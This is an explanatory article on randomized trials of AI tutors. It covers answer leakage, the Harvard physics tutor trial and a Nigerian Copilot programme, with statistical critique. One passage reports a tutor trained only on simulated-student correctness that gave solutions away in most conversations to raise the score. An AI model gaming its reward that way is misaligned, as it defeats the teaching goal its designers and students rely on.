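# Randomized trials of AI tutors designed to teach: what students learned

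## What does a trial of an AI tutor measure?

An AI tutor is a program that a student converses with to learn. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation and explain things. The student types a question, an attempted answer or a half-formed idea, and the tutor replies in ordinary language. Before LLMs, a conversational tutor took much more handwork. AutoTutor, from the early 2000s, worked well, but its makers had to write every teaching move, piece of subject knowledge and feedback rule by hand, according to the survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026). Today a single written instruction can set up a fluent tutor, and Khanmigo, the tutor of the online education provider Khan Academy, already reaches millions of students.

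Since 2023, researchers have tested such tutors in randomized controlled trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the condition. In some trials, students talked to the AI themselves, while in others the AI assisted a human tutor, who alone saw its suggestions. The trials also differ in what they counted as success, which explains some of the apparent disagreement among their results.

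### Why a chatbot answers and a tutor holds back

An ordinary chatbot will usually solve a homework problem if given one. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, attribute this to training, because developers optimize LLMs mainly to provide answers, while good teaching often means withholding them for a time. Developers also train their models to be helpful, and *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a set of tests for expert-level writing tasks, points out that this kind of helpfulness may not match the goals of teaching. An immediate answer suits someone who wants a result, but it deprives a learner of the chance to work it out.

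Researchers call this failure answer leakage, and it covers more than stating the final result. The scoring guide of *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of how evenly LLM tutors treat students from different groups, gives the example of a pupil multiplying 2 by 12. The tutor leaks if it writes 24 or if it writes 20 + 4, which leaves the pupil only the addition. A physics tutor leaks if it explains that wind pushes sand up one face of a dune and gravity pulls it down the other before the student has reasoned about why dunes move. Asking a question, hinting at a direction or confirming what the student has already produced does not count as leakage.

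Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured how often LLM tutors give away the solution. They gave several tutors 500 mathematics problems and had another LLM play the student. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, gave the solution away in 35% of conversations, while LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model tuned for teaching, did so in about 1%. Those models are now old, and the exact rates matter less than the conflict between withholding the solution and raising the student's score. The simulated student's success rate on the problem rose by 33 percentage points after a conversation with GPT-4o, but by only 4 points after one with LearnLM. The simulated student could still see the whole conversation when it answered, so a tutor could raise the score just by giving the solution.

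The same team then trained a tutor of its own by trial and error, scoring each finished conversation with a reward that had two parts:

reward = share of correct student answers − λ, where the penalty λ applies only if an AI judge rejects the teaching

With λ at zero, training rewarded only correct answers. The resulting tutor leaked the solution in 89.5% of conversations and raised the student's success by 36 points, compared with 5.4% and 21 points when λ was 1.5. These figures show that measuring success too soon after the help can favour the worse teacher, though they don't measure learning, since no human student took part.

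### What pedagogical design adds

A pedagogically designed tutor has instructions or extra training that make it follow teaching principles. One principle is to offer questions and hints before answers. Another is scaffolding, which means breaking a task into steps and giving support that the tutor withdraws as the student improves. With the equation 3x + 5 = 20, the tutor might first ask how to get the x term alone on one side. On the next equation it might ask only where to begin, and on the third it would wait for the student to start.

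Another element is feedback on the student's own error. When solving 3x + 5 = 20, a student who answers 25/3 has added the 5 instead of subtracting it, while a student who answers 15 has subtracted correctly but forgotten to divide. These students need different replies, and a standard worked solution doesn't directly address either mistake.

All of this assumes that the tutor knows the right answer. LLMs can reason wrongly, and feedback based on wrong reasoning can hinder a learner, as *ExpertLongBench* also warns. Designers therefore often put the correct solution in the tutor's hidden instructions, so that the model can focus on guiding the student. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) compares four set-ups, which differ in whether the tutor is given the correct solution and whether it is told if the student's answer is right.

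*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven LLMs responded to the same student errors. The larger LLMs came close to the experts in rated quality, but they used fewer of the experts' discussion moves and wrote longer, more polite replies. Replies that pressed the student for reasoning or restated the student's idea tended to earn higher ratings, while very polite replies tended to earn lower ones. These ratings apply to single replies and don't show whether any student learned from them.

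Tutors also don't always behave in use as they were designed to. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 real conversations with 35 chatbots that college educators had configured with written instructions. Some of the chatbots were tutors, while others answered course questions or helped with tasks. An AI judge, which agreed closely with human coders on a sample of 45 conversations, found that the chatbots skipped steps their instructions required in 53.8% of cases. They gave full answers too early in 8.6%. In 5.7%, they kept guiding when the student needed something simpler, for example by asking leading questions about a definition the student only had to look up.

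Correcting one of these faults can make the other more common. When Liu and colleagues added general corrective instructions to ten of the chatbots and tested them with 200 college students, excessive guidance fell from 17.5% of conversations to 0.8%, but early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. A trial's description of its tutor is therefore only an account of how the tutor was meant to behave, and conversation logs are needed to check how it did behave.

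### Who gets the tutor

The simplest trial randomly assigns each student to one of two equal groups. One group uses the AI tutor, and the other gets something else, such as an ordinary lesson, a textbook, a human tutor or active learning (class teaching in which students solve problems and discuss them instead of only listening). The result depends as much on what the comparison group gets as on the tutor. For example, students might learn more from the tutor than from an hour of silent reading, but less than from a well-run class.

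Schools often find it impractical to treat pupils in the same class differently, so researchers assign whole classes or schools. The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), a US Department of Education programme that grades education research, calls this cluster-level assignment. Because pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and good or bad weeks, 300 pupils in ten classes provide much less information than 300 pupils assigned individually. With only one class in each group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the AI tutor from the effect of the teacher.

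A trial can also randomize each session. Each time a student opens a tutoring session, the system randomly picks a condition, so one student may get several over a term. This design quickly yields many comparisons and suits questions about what happens during a session or just after it. It cannot show how a term with one kind of tutor affects exam results, because by the end of the term every student has had a mixture.

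A crossover design gives each student both conditions in turn. One group studies topic A with the AI tutor and topic B in class, and the other group does the reverse. The Harvard physics trial used this design. Each student is compared with themselves, so differences in talent or diligence between students mostly cancel out, and a fairly small trial can detect an effect. Teaching each topic both ways also helps keep a difference in difficulty between the topics from skewing the comparison. Crossovers work best over short periods. Once everyone has used the tutor, there is no group without it to compare against at the end of the year, and habits from the first condition may carry over into the second.

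Random assignment keeps groups comparable only while they stay intact. Suppose 100 students start in each group, and 30 of the weakest leave the tutor group before the final test while 5 leave the other. The tutor group's average rises even if nobody has learned anything. This uneven loss is called differential attrition, and if it exceeds the Clearinghouse's limits, its reviewers no longer treat the groups as comparable.

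### Four outcomes, and a fifth thing

If a class practises percentage discounts with an AI tutor, researchers could count how many practice problems the pupils get right while the tutor is there to help. This measures performance with the AI present, which reflects both what the pupils can do and what the tutor can do.

The researchers could instead close the tutor and set similar discount problems straight afterwards. This unassisted test measures what pupils learned from the session and still remember minutes later. A harder test would ask about tax or interest, which the pupils had not practised. Success on those problems is called transfer, and it suggests that pupils understood percentages rather than just memorizing a procedure. The researchers could also return unannounced six weeks later to measure retention. The four results may differ. For example, pupils who got quick answers from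 the tutor may do better than others during practice but worse on the unassisted test.

The Clearinghouse rejects tests that are "overaligned" with a programme, such as a vocabulary test built on passages that only one group read, because they reward familiarity with the material. The rule doesn't apply to skills that have to be taught, such as reciting the alphabet.

Few trials measure the more demanding outcomes. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of LLM tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Ten measured learning in real students, and only one of those tested either transfer or delayed retention. Many of the others were not designed to measure learning, since they developed a component or a way of scoring replies. But even among the 34 studies that followed the tutoring to a result for the learner or the task, only those ten measured learning.

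Satisfaction data record what students or tutors report about enjoyment, engagement, helpfulness or quality. Students can reliably report that a session was pleasant, but they can't directly know how much they will remember in six weeks or how much the other group learned. One experiment that Adak and colleagues cite tested Ruffle&Riley, a tutor in which two AI characters work through a prepared script. Students were more engaged with it than with reading similar material, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term. Satisfaction still matters because students who dislike a voluntary tool can stop using it.

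### From test scores to effect sizes

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common scale. The effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the students' scores spread around the average. Imagine a trial in which the tutor group averages 75 points and the comparison group 70, with an SD of 20:

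effect size = (75 − 70) / 20 = 0.25 SD

If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the tutor group scores higher than about 60% of the comparison group. The effect size also depends on the SD. If the students' scores had varied less, with an SD of 10, the same five-point difference would have produced an effect size of 0.5.

Small trials estimate effects less precisely than large ones. With 100 students in each group, an estimated effect size of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) of about −0.03 to 0.53, so the trial has not ruled out zero effect. With 400 in each group, the interval narrows to roughly 0.11 to 0.39. Researchers call a result null when its interval includes zero, but a small trial can produce a null result even when the tutor has a useful effect.

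Next comes the question of who used the tutor. Suppose that in the invented trial only half of the students with access ever opened it, and that the offer did nothing for the rest. The five-point difference is an average over both halves: ten points for the users and zero for the others. Ten points on an SD of 20 is 0.5. So the trial has two correct answers. The intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone assigned to the tutor group whether or not they used it, is 0.25 SD. The effect of use, estimated for those who used the tutor because they were offered it, is 0.5 SD. In general,

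effect of use = intention-to-treat effect / difference in the share of users between the groups

Comparing users with non-users directly would undo the randomization, because students who choose to open a tutor may be keener or better organized and might have scored higher anyway. Dividing the effect of the offer by take-up avoids this, because it relies only on the difference that chance created. The Clearinghouse calls the result the complier average causal effect and accepts it under certain conditions. One is that anyone who took up any part of the programme must count as a user. If a trial counted only students with ten hours or more, the estimate would wrongly attribute to them any gains made by students who used the tutor for five. The estimate would also be wrong if the offer itself affected non-users, for example because they sat idle during tutor time while the comparison group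 had a lesson.

Which figure is more useful depends on the decision. A head teacher buying licences for a whole school wants the intention-to-treat effect, since some pupils there will ignore the tutor too. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, favour it for that reason. The effect of use matters more to a student who fully intends to use the tutor, though that estimate comes from willing users and may not hold for reluctant ones.

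In trials of human tutoring, the average effect on all assigned students (the intention-to-treat effect) used to be close to the effect on those who took part. Loeb and Robinson explain in *Tutoring* that early programmes were small and nearly all assigned students participated. Take-up of AI and opt-in tutoring is often much lower. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports one study in which 40 to 47% of students working on their own never used the AI platform. At that rate, a tutor that raised its users' scores by 0.30 SD would show an intention-to-treat effect of only 0.16 to 0.18 SD.

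### The yardstick of human tutoring

The best-known result in the field, a gain of about two standard deviations (SDs) from tutoring, comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984). It drew on experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils in grades four, five and eight to one of three forms of teaching, for 11 periods of probability or cartography over three weeks. One group had a conventional class of about 30. A second had a similar class plus "mastery learning", in which pupils took regular quizzes, received corrections and then took a second quiz. The third had a tutor and the same quizzes and corrections. The average tutored pupil scored about two SDs above the conventional class's average, higher than 98% of that class. The average mastery-learning pupil scored about one SD above the conventional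 average.

Bloom concluded that most pupils could reach this level, and he asked researchers to find a cheaper way to get them there. Technologists have cited the number ever since. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted Khanmigo in 2023 with a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* re-examines the two dissertations and finds that the experiments were careful but that nobody has replicated their result. The tests were narrow and covered topics new to the pupils, which makes large gains easier to achieve. Tutored pupils had specially trained tutors, took extra quizzes, got corrections until they scored 80 or 90%, and by Burke's account received about an hour more instruction a week. The mastery-learning group, which had the quizzes and corrections without a tutor, gained about 1.1 SD, so roughly half of the two-sigma gain came from something other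 than tutoring.

Modern reviews put the benefit far lower. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD, down from 0.37 in a 2020 version. *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*, in Education Next, equates 0.29 SD with about four extra months of learning for a typical elementary pupil. Kraft and colleagues found a higher average across 265 trials, 0.42 SD, but larger programmes had smaller effects. Among US programmes judged by standardized tests, those serving 400 to 999 students averaged 0.21 SD and those serving 1,000 or more averaged 0.16. Larger programmes tended to have more students per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring. Small studies may also overstate the benefit because they often recruit similar students, whose narrow spread of scores inflates the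 effect size.

These averages are still large for education, where most programmes yield 0.1 SD or less. They describe schoolchildren, mainly in reading and mathematics, so they are a rough guide at best for a week of university physics. Effect sizes also depend on the type of test, which also complicates meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies) of AI in education. A 1982 review that *Two-Sigma Tutoring* cites found that human tutoring averaged 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on broader standardized ones. A gain of 0.3 SD from an AI tutor is therefore in the range of ordinary human tutoring if it is measured on a standardized test, but probably well below that range if it is measured on a quiz about yesterday's lesson.

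## Did Harvard physics students learn more from an AI tutor than in class?

In autumn 2023, 194 Harvard undergraduates each took one physics lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. On average, they scored higher after the AI lesson, and they usually spent less time on it. Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, ran the trial with three colleagues. Their paper, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, was published in *Scientific Reports* in June 2025, after an early version appeared online in 2024. Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, called the trial the first scientific proof she had seen that ChatGPT can help students learn more.

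### One lesson each way

The students were taking Physical Sciences 2, an introductory course for life-science majors. According to *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, an article in the university's own Harvard Gazette, one group went to class in the first week while the other had a lesson with the tutor at home, and the following week they swapped. One lesson covered surface tension and the other fluid flow. Students took a short test at the start and end of each session.

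This crossover guards against chance differences in ability between the groups. Suppose Group 1 happened to contain stronger students, who would score 0.3 points higher on any test, and the tutor adds 0.8 points. In the first week, Group 2 has the tutor and leads by only 0.5 points. In the second week, Group 1 has it and leads by 1.1. The two leads average 0.8, the tutor's true effect. In the real trial, as Barshay reports, students learned more with the tutor on both topics, so neither a stronger group nor an easier topic readily explains the result.

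The researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so students assigned to the tutor presumably used it. The effect of offering the tutor should therefore be nearly the same as the effect of using it. But the trial didn't measure how many students would use the tutor unsupervised. Barshay doubted that even highly motivated Harvard students would use it regularly on their own initiative.

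### A demanding comparison

Kestin's students start by working on problems with their peers while he gives feedback, rather than listening to a traditional lecture. Explanations or short lectures come after they have tried and struggled. Research supports this way of teaching. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found an average improvement of 0.47 standard deviations from active learning in undergraduate science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Miller described Physical Sciences 2 as "a very tight operation" that its teachers had refined over many rounds.

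A long-time advocate of active learning points out that outperforming an active-learning class is more impressive than outperforming a dull lecture. The advocate, writing in the University of Virginia teaching resource *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics*, admits to being "a little alarmed" by the study.

A strong class also makes it harder for the tutor to show a large advantage. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) lists the Harvard trial among those that compare AI with another active form of teaching. The tutor's advantage would have been larger if the trial had compared it with no lesson.

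Even a good course can include a poor class, though, and a poor class on fluid flow would have affected everyone who attended it. Kestin also built the tutor, taught the course and led the study. Nothing suggests that he taught the class worse than usual, but a repeat by people who had no part in building the tutor would be stronger evidence.

### How the team built the tutor

Kestin began work on the tutor's website in the summer of 2023. The tutor, which he named PS2 Pal after the course, ran on GPT-4, the OpenAI model then used in the paid version of ChatGPT. The team drew on its teaching experience to write instructions for each lesson and refined them before students used the tutor. A list of the lesson's activities appeared beside the chat window, so students worked through a planned sequence and did not have to think of questions.

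PS2 Pal's instructions limited each reply to a few sentences, because Kestin found ChatGPT long-winded and wanted to avoid overloading students. The tutor could give only one step of a solution per message, and it had to encourage students to think and make an attempt before it revealed an answer. It could eventually give the answer, so a student who was really stuck could still get through the problem.

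Like other developers, the team gave the model the correct solutions. Burns (2026) explains in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* that the prompts contained step-by-step solutions to improve the model's explanations and stop it from inventing false ones.

An invented example shows how these parts work together. A student is asked what happens to the speed of water when a pipe narrows to half its cross-sectional area, and answers that the speed halves because there is less room. PS2 Pal's instructions contain the solution, which is that the speed doubles because the same volume of water must pass every point each second. PS2 Pal would withhold this solution and might ask how much water passes through the wide part each second compared with the narrow part. Once the student sees that the amounts are equal, it could ask how fast the water has to move to get the same volume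 through half the area.

The team also tried to give both kinds of lesson the same content. Students worked on the same activities at home as in class, and Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in the classroom. That rules out one explanation, that the tutor had better problems.

Kestin attributes the tutor's success to the teaching principles in its instructions, because other developers had also given their chatbots answer keys but had seen poorer results. He may be right, but his trial had no group that studied surface tension with plain ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much those principles added.

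### What "double the gain" means

Students averaged about 4.4 points on the test after the AI lesson and about 3.6 after the class. A score of 4.4 is 22% higher than 3.6, yet Harvard Gazette reports that learning gains were "about double", and Barshay writes "more than twice". (The Gazette's headline attaches the doubling to engagement, but the article reports it for learning.) These figures are compatible, because a gain counts only what students added to their average score before the lesson:

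ratio of gains = (4.4 − pre-test average) / (3.6 − pre-test average)

If the pre-test average was 2.8, students gained 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class, a ratio of exactly 2. With the same final scores, the ratio would be 1.8 if the pre-test average was 2.6, 2.3 if it was 3.0, and 1.2 if it was zero. The tutor's lead is 0.8 points in every case.

So "double" depends heavily on how much students already knew and on how little one class added to their scores. It doesn't mean that they knew twice as much physics after the AI lesson, or that a term with the tutor would teach them twice as much. Readers also can't compare the ratio with the results of other trials, which usually report effect sizes.

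*Enhanced Learning Through the Integration of AI and Best Practices*, a conference abstract by Miller and Kestin, reports "learning gains approaching a standard deviation", which is the closest the team's own summaries come to an effect size. If this refers to the difference between the two conditions, the average student after the AI lesson scored higher than roughly four in five students after the class. That would be far above the average for human tutoring in modern reviews, but it is fairer to compare it with the 0.84 SD that human tutors averaged on narrow tests written by researchers. Even that comparison is imperfect, because PS2 Pal was tested against a strong class.

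Students also spent less time with the tutor than in class. Exame's *Alunos de física aprenderam mais com tutor de IA* (2026), a Brazilian press report, gives a median of about 49 minutes at home against 75 in class. Other press reports give 60 minutes for the class, perhaps because they leave out the tests. Even by that figure, the typical student spent about 11 minutes less with the tutor, so students did not learn more simply by studying longer.

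### What else changed when students stayed at home

Daniel Ernst recommends the trial in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, an annotated bibliography entry for the Center for Engaged Learning, partly because it tries to isolate the medium through which students learn. The shared activities and feedback notes partly achieve this. But students using PS2 Pal also worked at home, at their own speed, without classmates, and got a reply to everything they typed. Any of these differences could have raised their scores.

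This objection draws on an old argument, which Potkalitsky applies to the Harvard trial in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* In 1983 Richard Clark compared teaching media to delivery trucks, which don't change the nutritional value of the groceries they carry. He argued that when a new medium seems to improve learning, the cause may be the teaching method that arrived with it. The Harvard trial compared one whole package with another, without varying the medium or the scaffolding separately, so Potkalitsky goes too far in concluding that it is a study of scaffolding.

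Pacing is perhaps the most plausible alternative explanation. A class moves at one speed, and Miller observed that students with a strong background can get bored while those without one struggle to keep up. She thought the tutor's ability to support both was probably its biggest advantage. The median time doesn't show how much individual students' times varied. A student who already understood surface tension could finish in half an hour, and one who was lost could take longer than the class would have allowed, yet the median could still be shorter than the class. Contractor and Reyes point out that when students choose how long to study, the measured effect combines changes in how they use their time and in how much they learn per hour. Their own experiment gave students with and without AI the same 35-minute limit.

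A third group at Harvard could have helped to separate these causes. These students would have worked at home at their own pace, with the same activities and written solutions but no chatbot. If they had scored as well as the students with PS2 Pal, the cause would be pacing or the quiet of a dorm room. If they had scored no better than the class, the conversation with the tutor would be the more likely cause.

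It would be odd to subtract the benefit of individual feedback from the tutor's effect, because providing it is what an AI tutor is for. An instructor with a full classroom can respond to only some of the students' attempts, whereas PS2 Pal responded to each student. A university can judge whether the whole package taught these lessons better without separating the effects of its parts, but it would need to separate them to build a different tutor or improve its classes.

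The researchers believe that personal feedback and self-pacing gave the tutor its advantage. In Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn, not just do assignments* (2025), Miller later contrasted the tutor with a traditional classroom where students mostly sit passively and listen. That is a fair criticism of lectures, but the comparison class in her trial spent much of its time solving problems, so passive listening can hardly explain the whole difference.

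### The test, the topics and the students

Potkalitsky's other main criticism is that the researchers wrote the tests themselves, on the material that the tutor taught. He is right that this tends to produce larger effects than a broad exam would. However, the class covered the same material with the same activities, so the tests gave neither lesson an obvious advantage. Still, if students in class also learned to defend an idea in discussion or to spot the flaw in a classmate's reasoning, a short physics test would probably miss it and so understate what they learned. Kestin himself thinks that students learn a great deal from each other this way.

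Students took the final test at the end of each session, so the trial measured what they knew minutes after the lesson. Only a later test could show whether the lead lasted, and in October 2025 Kestin said that follow-up research on retention was in progress. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College studied a technical topic and wrote an essay about it. Those allowed to use an ordinary chatbot scored 0.28 SD higher than those using traditional resources on an immediate test without AI, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. That is mildly encouraging, but the experiment didn't compare a purpose-built tutor with a taught class, so it doesn't show how much of PS2 Pal's lead would last.

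Two lessons are also a small sample of physics. With 194 students, the trial gives a fairly precise estimate for surface tension and fluid flow, but it can't show what would happen with other topics. According to Exame, the researchers warn that structured AI teaching may not beat active learning in every context, and that tasks that combine several concepts or require critical thinking may bring other difficulties. When Kestin tried PS2 Pal as a study assistant for homework, he saw promising signs on basic problems but not on advanced ones. He said this in 2024, and current models are far better at hard physics, though that alone doesn't make them better at teaching it.

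All the students came from one highly selective university. They were used to tests and to studying alone, and could probably tell when they had not understood something. Students without these habits might accept the tutor's hints passively or give up sooner, or they might benefit more from patient individual help. The Harvard trial cannot show which is more common. Novelty may also have helped. ChatGPT was less than a year old, each student had only one lesson with the tutor, and students reported feeling more engaged and motivated than in class.

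### A tutor before class

Kestin told Barshay that he intended to go on teaching in person and did not mean the trial's title as an argument for ending in-person classes. He would like the tutor to introduce students to new topics before class, as assigned reading might. Students with less background would then arrive less far behind, and he could spend less time on vocabulary and basics and more on advanced problems and creative work.

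Kestin thought AI was good at introducing a topic because this takes little knowledge of the student and little judgement about how to teach it. He thought it did less well when it had to build on what a student had learned in earlier classes or find a comparison that would make sense to that student. Barshay noted the irony that AI tutors might not be very good at what people usually mean by tutoring.

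The abstract of *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* makes a stronger claim, presenting the findings as a compelling case for "broad adoption". This is consistent with Kestin's advice if adoption means using the tutor to prepare for class. But the trial did not test that use, because for each topic a student had either the tutor or the class. Combining the two might work better than either alone, since prepared students can get more out of a discussion. It might also add little, if the class mostly repeated what the tutor had taught. To test the tutor as preparation, researchers would have to send all students to the same class and randomly assign some to prepare with the tutor and others with a textbook chapter.

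According to the 2024 reports, the home lesson with the AI tutor was not paired with a class. The 2025 Harvard Gazette article instead describes the study as comparing a typical classroom with a "flipped" one, where students learn the core lesson from the bot and then bring their questions to class. The researchers hope teachers will use the tutor this way.

Kestin and his colleagues have since built TeachGPT, a platform that combines a chatbot with video lectures and practice quizzes for particular courses, according to GBH News' *With AI common on campus, some educators are leaning in* (2025). One student said he now came to class with a good grasp of the day's material. Other universities have also begun to test AI alongside ordinary teaching. Li and colleagues found that exam scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations when instructors designed AI tools for their own courses.

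## What did AI tutoring programmes achieve in Nigeria and Ghana?

In June and July 2024, a World Bank team ran a randomized trial of an after-school programme in Benin City, in southern Nigeria. Working two to a computer, 15-year-olds studied English with Microsoft Copilot, a free general-purpose chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. The Harvard students, by contrast, worked alone with a tutor their teachers had built for the course. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) report in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* that students who won a place scored 0.31 SD higher on the final test than those who did not, a gain they equate with two years of ordinary schooling.

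### Twelve sessions in the computer lab

The team chose nine public schools that had computer labs and told all first-year senior secondary students there about the programme. Of these students, 52% signed up. A computer then picked 657 of the volunteers at random for the programme and left 671 as a comparison group, who attended only their normal lessons.

Students given a place in the programme had two 90-minute sessions a week, twelve in all, in groups of about 30. In the first session, teachers introduced Copilot and warned that it could invent facts and that students could rely on it too much. Each later session covered one topic from the national English curriculum. The teacher supplied an opening prompt, and students then worked in pairs, talking to the chatbot freely, asking it questions, doing exercises and getting feedback. Teachers had three days of training and a guide with suggested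 follow-up questions. They walked around and kept students on task but did not lecture.

The opening prompts told Copilot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. Their designers drew on research about learning, such as the finding that students remember more when they recall material than when they reread it. They also used names and customs from southern Nigeria. In an invented example, a prompt tells Copilot to explain reported speech through a conversation at a Benin City market, quiz a pair of students one question at a time and ask them to explain each mistake before correcting it.

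These students could see the prompt and type whatever they liked after it, whereas the Harvard tutor's instructions were hidden. The design therefore relied heavily on the teacher in the room. De Simone and colleagues did not analyse the conversations, so nobody knows how often Copilot behaved as intended.

Power cuts and internet failures were common, and many students had trouble creating accounts in the first weeks. Some teachers also let comparison students into the sessions. The team argues that these problems make its estimates conservative. Letting in comparison students did have that effect, because anything they learned narrowed the gap between the groups. But power cuts don't make the estimates conservative, since a programme in these schools would normally have to cope with them.

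### Scores on two tests

Students took the final test on paper, without AI, on 11 and 12 July, just as the sessions ended. Curriculum experts wrote the multiple-choice questions, most of which covered English and the rest AI and basic digital concepts. The intention-to-treat effects were 0.31 SD on the whole test, 0.24 in English, 0.31 in knowledge of AI and 0.14 in digital skills. The digital skills estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

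The overall figure of 0.31 includes questions about AI, which the programme taught and the comparison students' ordinary lessons presumably did not, so a gain on those questions is unsurprising. The English score is a better measure of the programme's effect, and the team named English as its main outcome.

The most important result comes from the schools' own end-of-term English exam, which was run independently of the programme and covered far more than the topics of the twelve sessions. (De Simone and colleagues say in one place that it covered the whole term's work and in another that it covered the whole year's.) Students who had won a place scored 0.21 SD higher on it, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.34. A programme can't easily produce that result by preparing students for its own test. The gain is about twice the median of 0.10 SD in education trials in low- and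 middle-income countries. But students took the exam on 12 July, the day after the last session, so it cannot show whether the gain lasted.

### Who gained more

Students who already did well gained more. On the full test, the estimated effect was about 0.46 SD for a student whose earlier exam mark was one SD above average, and 0.16 SD for a student one SD below. Students from better-off homes also gained more. De Simone and colleagues suggest that many poorer students had hardly used a computer before and spent part of the programme getting used to one.

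Girls gained about 0.38 SD, while the estimate for boys was close to zero. But boys made up less than a quarter of the students tested, and their data are compatible with anything from a substantial loss to a gain of 0.30 SD. The authors also warn that one girls-only school, which had done worse than the others before the programme, seems to have influenced the comparison.

The main result also depends heavily on one school. When De Simone and colleagues left out Idia College, the largest of the nine, the effect on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Leaving out any other school gave between 0.29 and 0.36. They attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and doesn't normally halve it. Idia College supplied roughly a third of the students, so the effect there must have been around 0.6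 SD. An average of 0.16 SD in the other eight schools would still be respectable, but a ministry planning the same programme elsewhere should not count on 0.31.

### Half the comparison group missed the test

Of the students with a place, 64% (422 of 657) took the final test, compared with 50% (337 of 671) of the comparison group. The main estimates also include only students with an earlier exam mark, which reduces the sample to 654, about half of those in the lottery. The team calls its results intention-to-treat effects, but they don't cover everyone it assigned.

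This differential attrition could bias the result either way. Students who had lost the lottery had little reason to sit an extra test, so the comparison students who came may have been unusually diligent, which would hide part of the effect. Weaker students may also have dropped out of the programme and skipped its test, which would exaggerate the effect. Earlier exam marks weakly support the second possibility. Among students who took the final test, those with a place had scored about 0.1 SD higher before the programme began. That difference may be due to chance, and the main estimates adjust for earlier marks, but they can't adjust for unmeasured differences in motivation.

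Lee bounds, a method that the economist David Lee devised, show how much damage such dropout could do. The method assumes that winning a place could bring a student to the test but never keep one away. The tested programme group then includes some students who came only because they had a place, and the comparison group has nobody like them. Out of every 100 students with a place, about 64 came, compared with 50 out of every 100 without one, so the surplus is 14 out of 64:

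share to trim = (64.2 − 50.2) / 64.2 ≈ 0.22

Nobody can tell which students make up this surplus, so the method calculates the effect at both extremes. Removing the top-scoring 22% of the tested programme group (about 92 students) gives the lowest plausible effect, and removing the bottom 22% gives the highest. The table compares the bounds that De Simone and colleagues published with their main estimates and a second correction, all in SDs.

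| Outcome | Main estimate | Reweighted for dropout | Published Lee bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| English | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| School's term exam | 0.21 | 0.13 | none |

These bounds are too close together for a 22% trim. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top or bottom 22% of a group shifts its average by about 0.38 SD. For the whole test, that would give bounds of roughly −0.07 and 0.69. The published range would fit a trim of only 1 or 2%. The team narrowed its bounds using information on each student's school, but this can't plausibly explain so large a difference.

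Counting only the 344 programme students and 310 comparison students in the main analysis reduces the trim to 12%, and the same rough calculation then gives bounds for English of about 0.01 and 0.46. The true effect is unlikely to be at either bound, because the surplus students would all have to be top scorers or all be bottom scorers. But the published table doesn't give the share the team trimmed, and without it the bounds are weak evidence that dropout did little to bias the results.

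The second correction gave more weight to tested students whose sex, school and earlier marks resembled those of the missing students. De Simone and colleagues describe the results as largely unchanged, which is fair for the whole test, but the effect on the term exam falls by a third, to 0.13 SD. The exam estimate uses only 636 students, so it probably leaves out most of those who skipped the programme's test, although their schools may hold exam marks that could have made up for the missing test scores.

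De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) released their data and code in *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*, so other researchers can check these calculations. World Bank analysts confirmed that the code reproduces the published results.

### How six weeks became two years

The comparison with years of schooling has reached policymakers. Barron, in *People-centred AI in education*, an article by one of the trial's authors, writes of gains equal to up to two years of typical schooling. The figure comes from a simple division:

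years of schooling = effect size / usual progress in one school year

The team's results imply that students usually progress by about 0.16 SD a year. At that rate, the English effect of 0.24 SD equals 1.5 years of progress, and the whole-test effect of 0.31 SD equals just under 2. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong, traces this rate to a World Bank report, which estimates that students in low- and middle-income countries gain 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy per school year.

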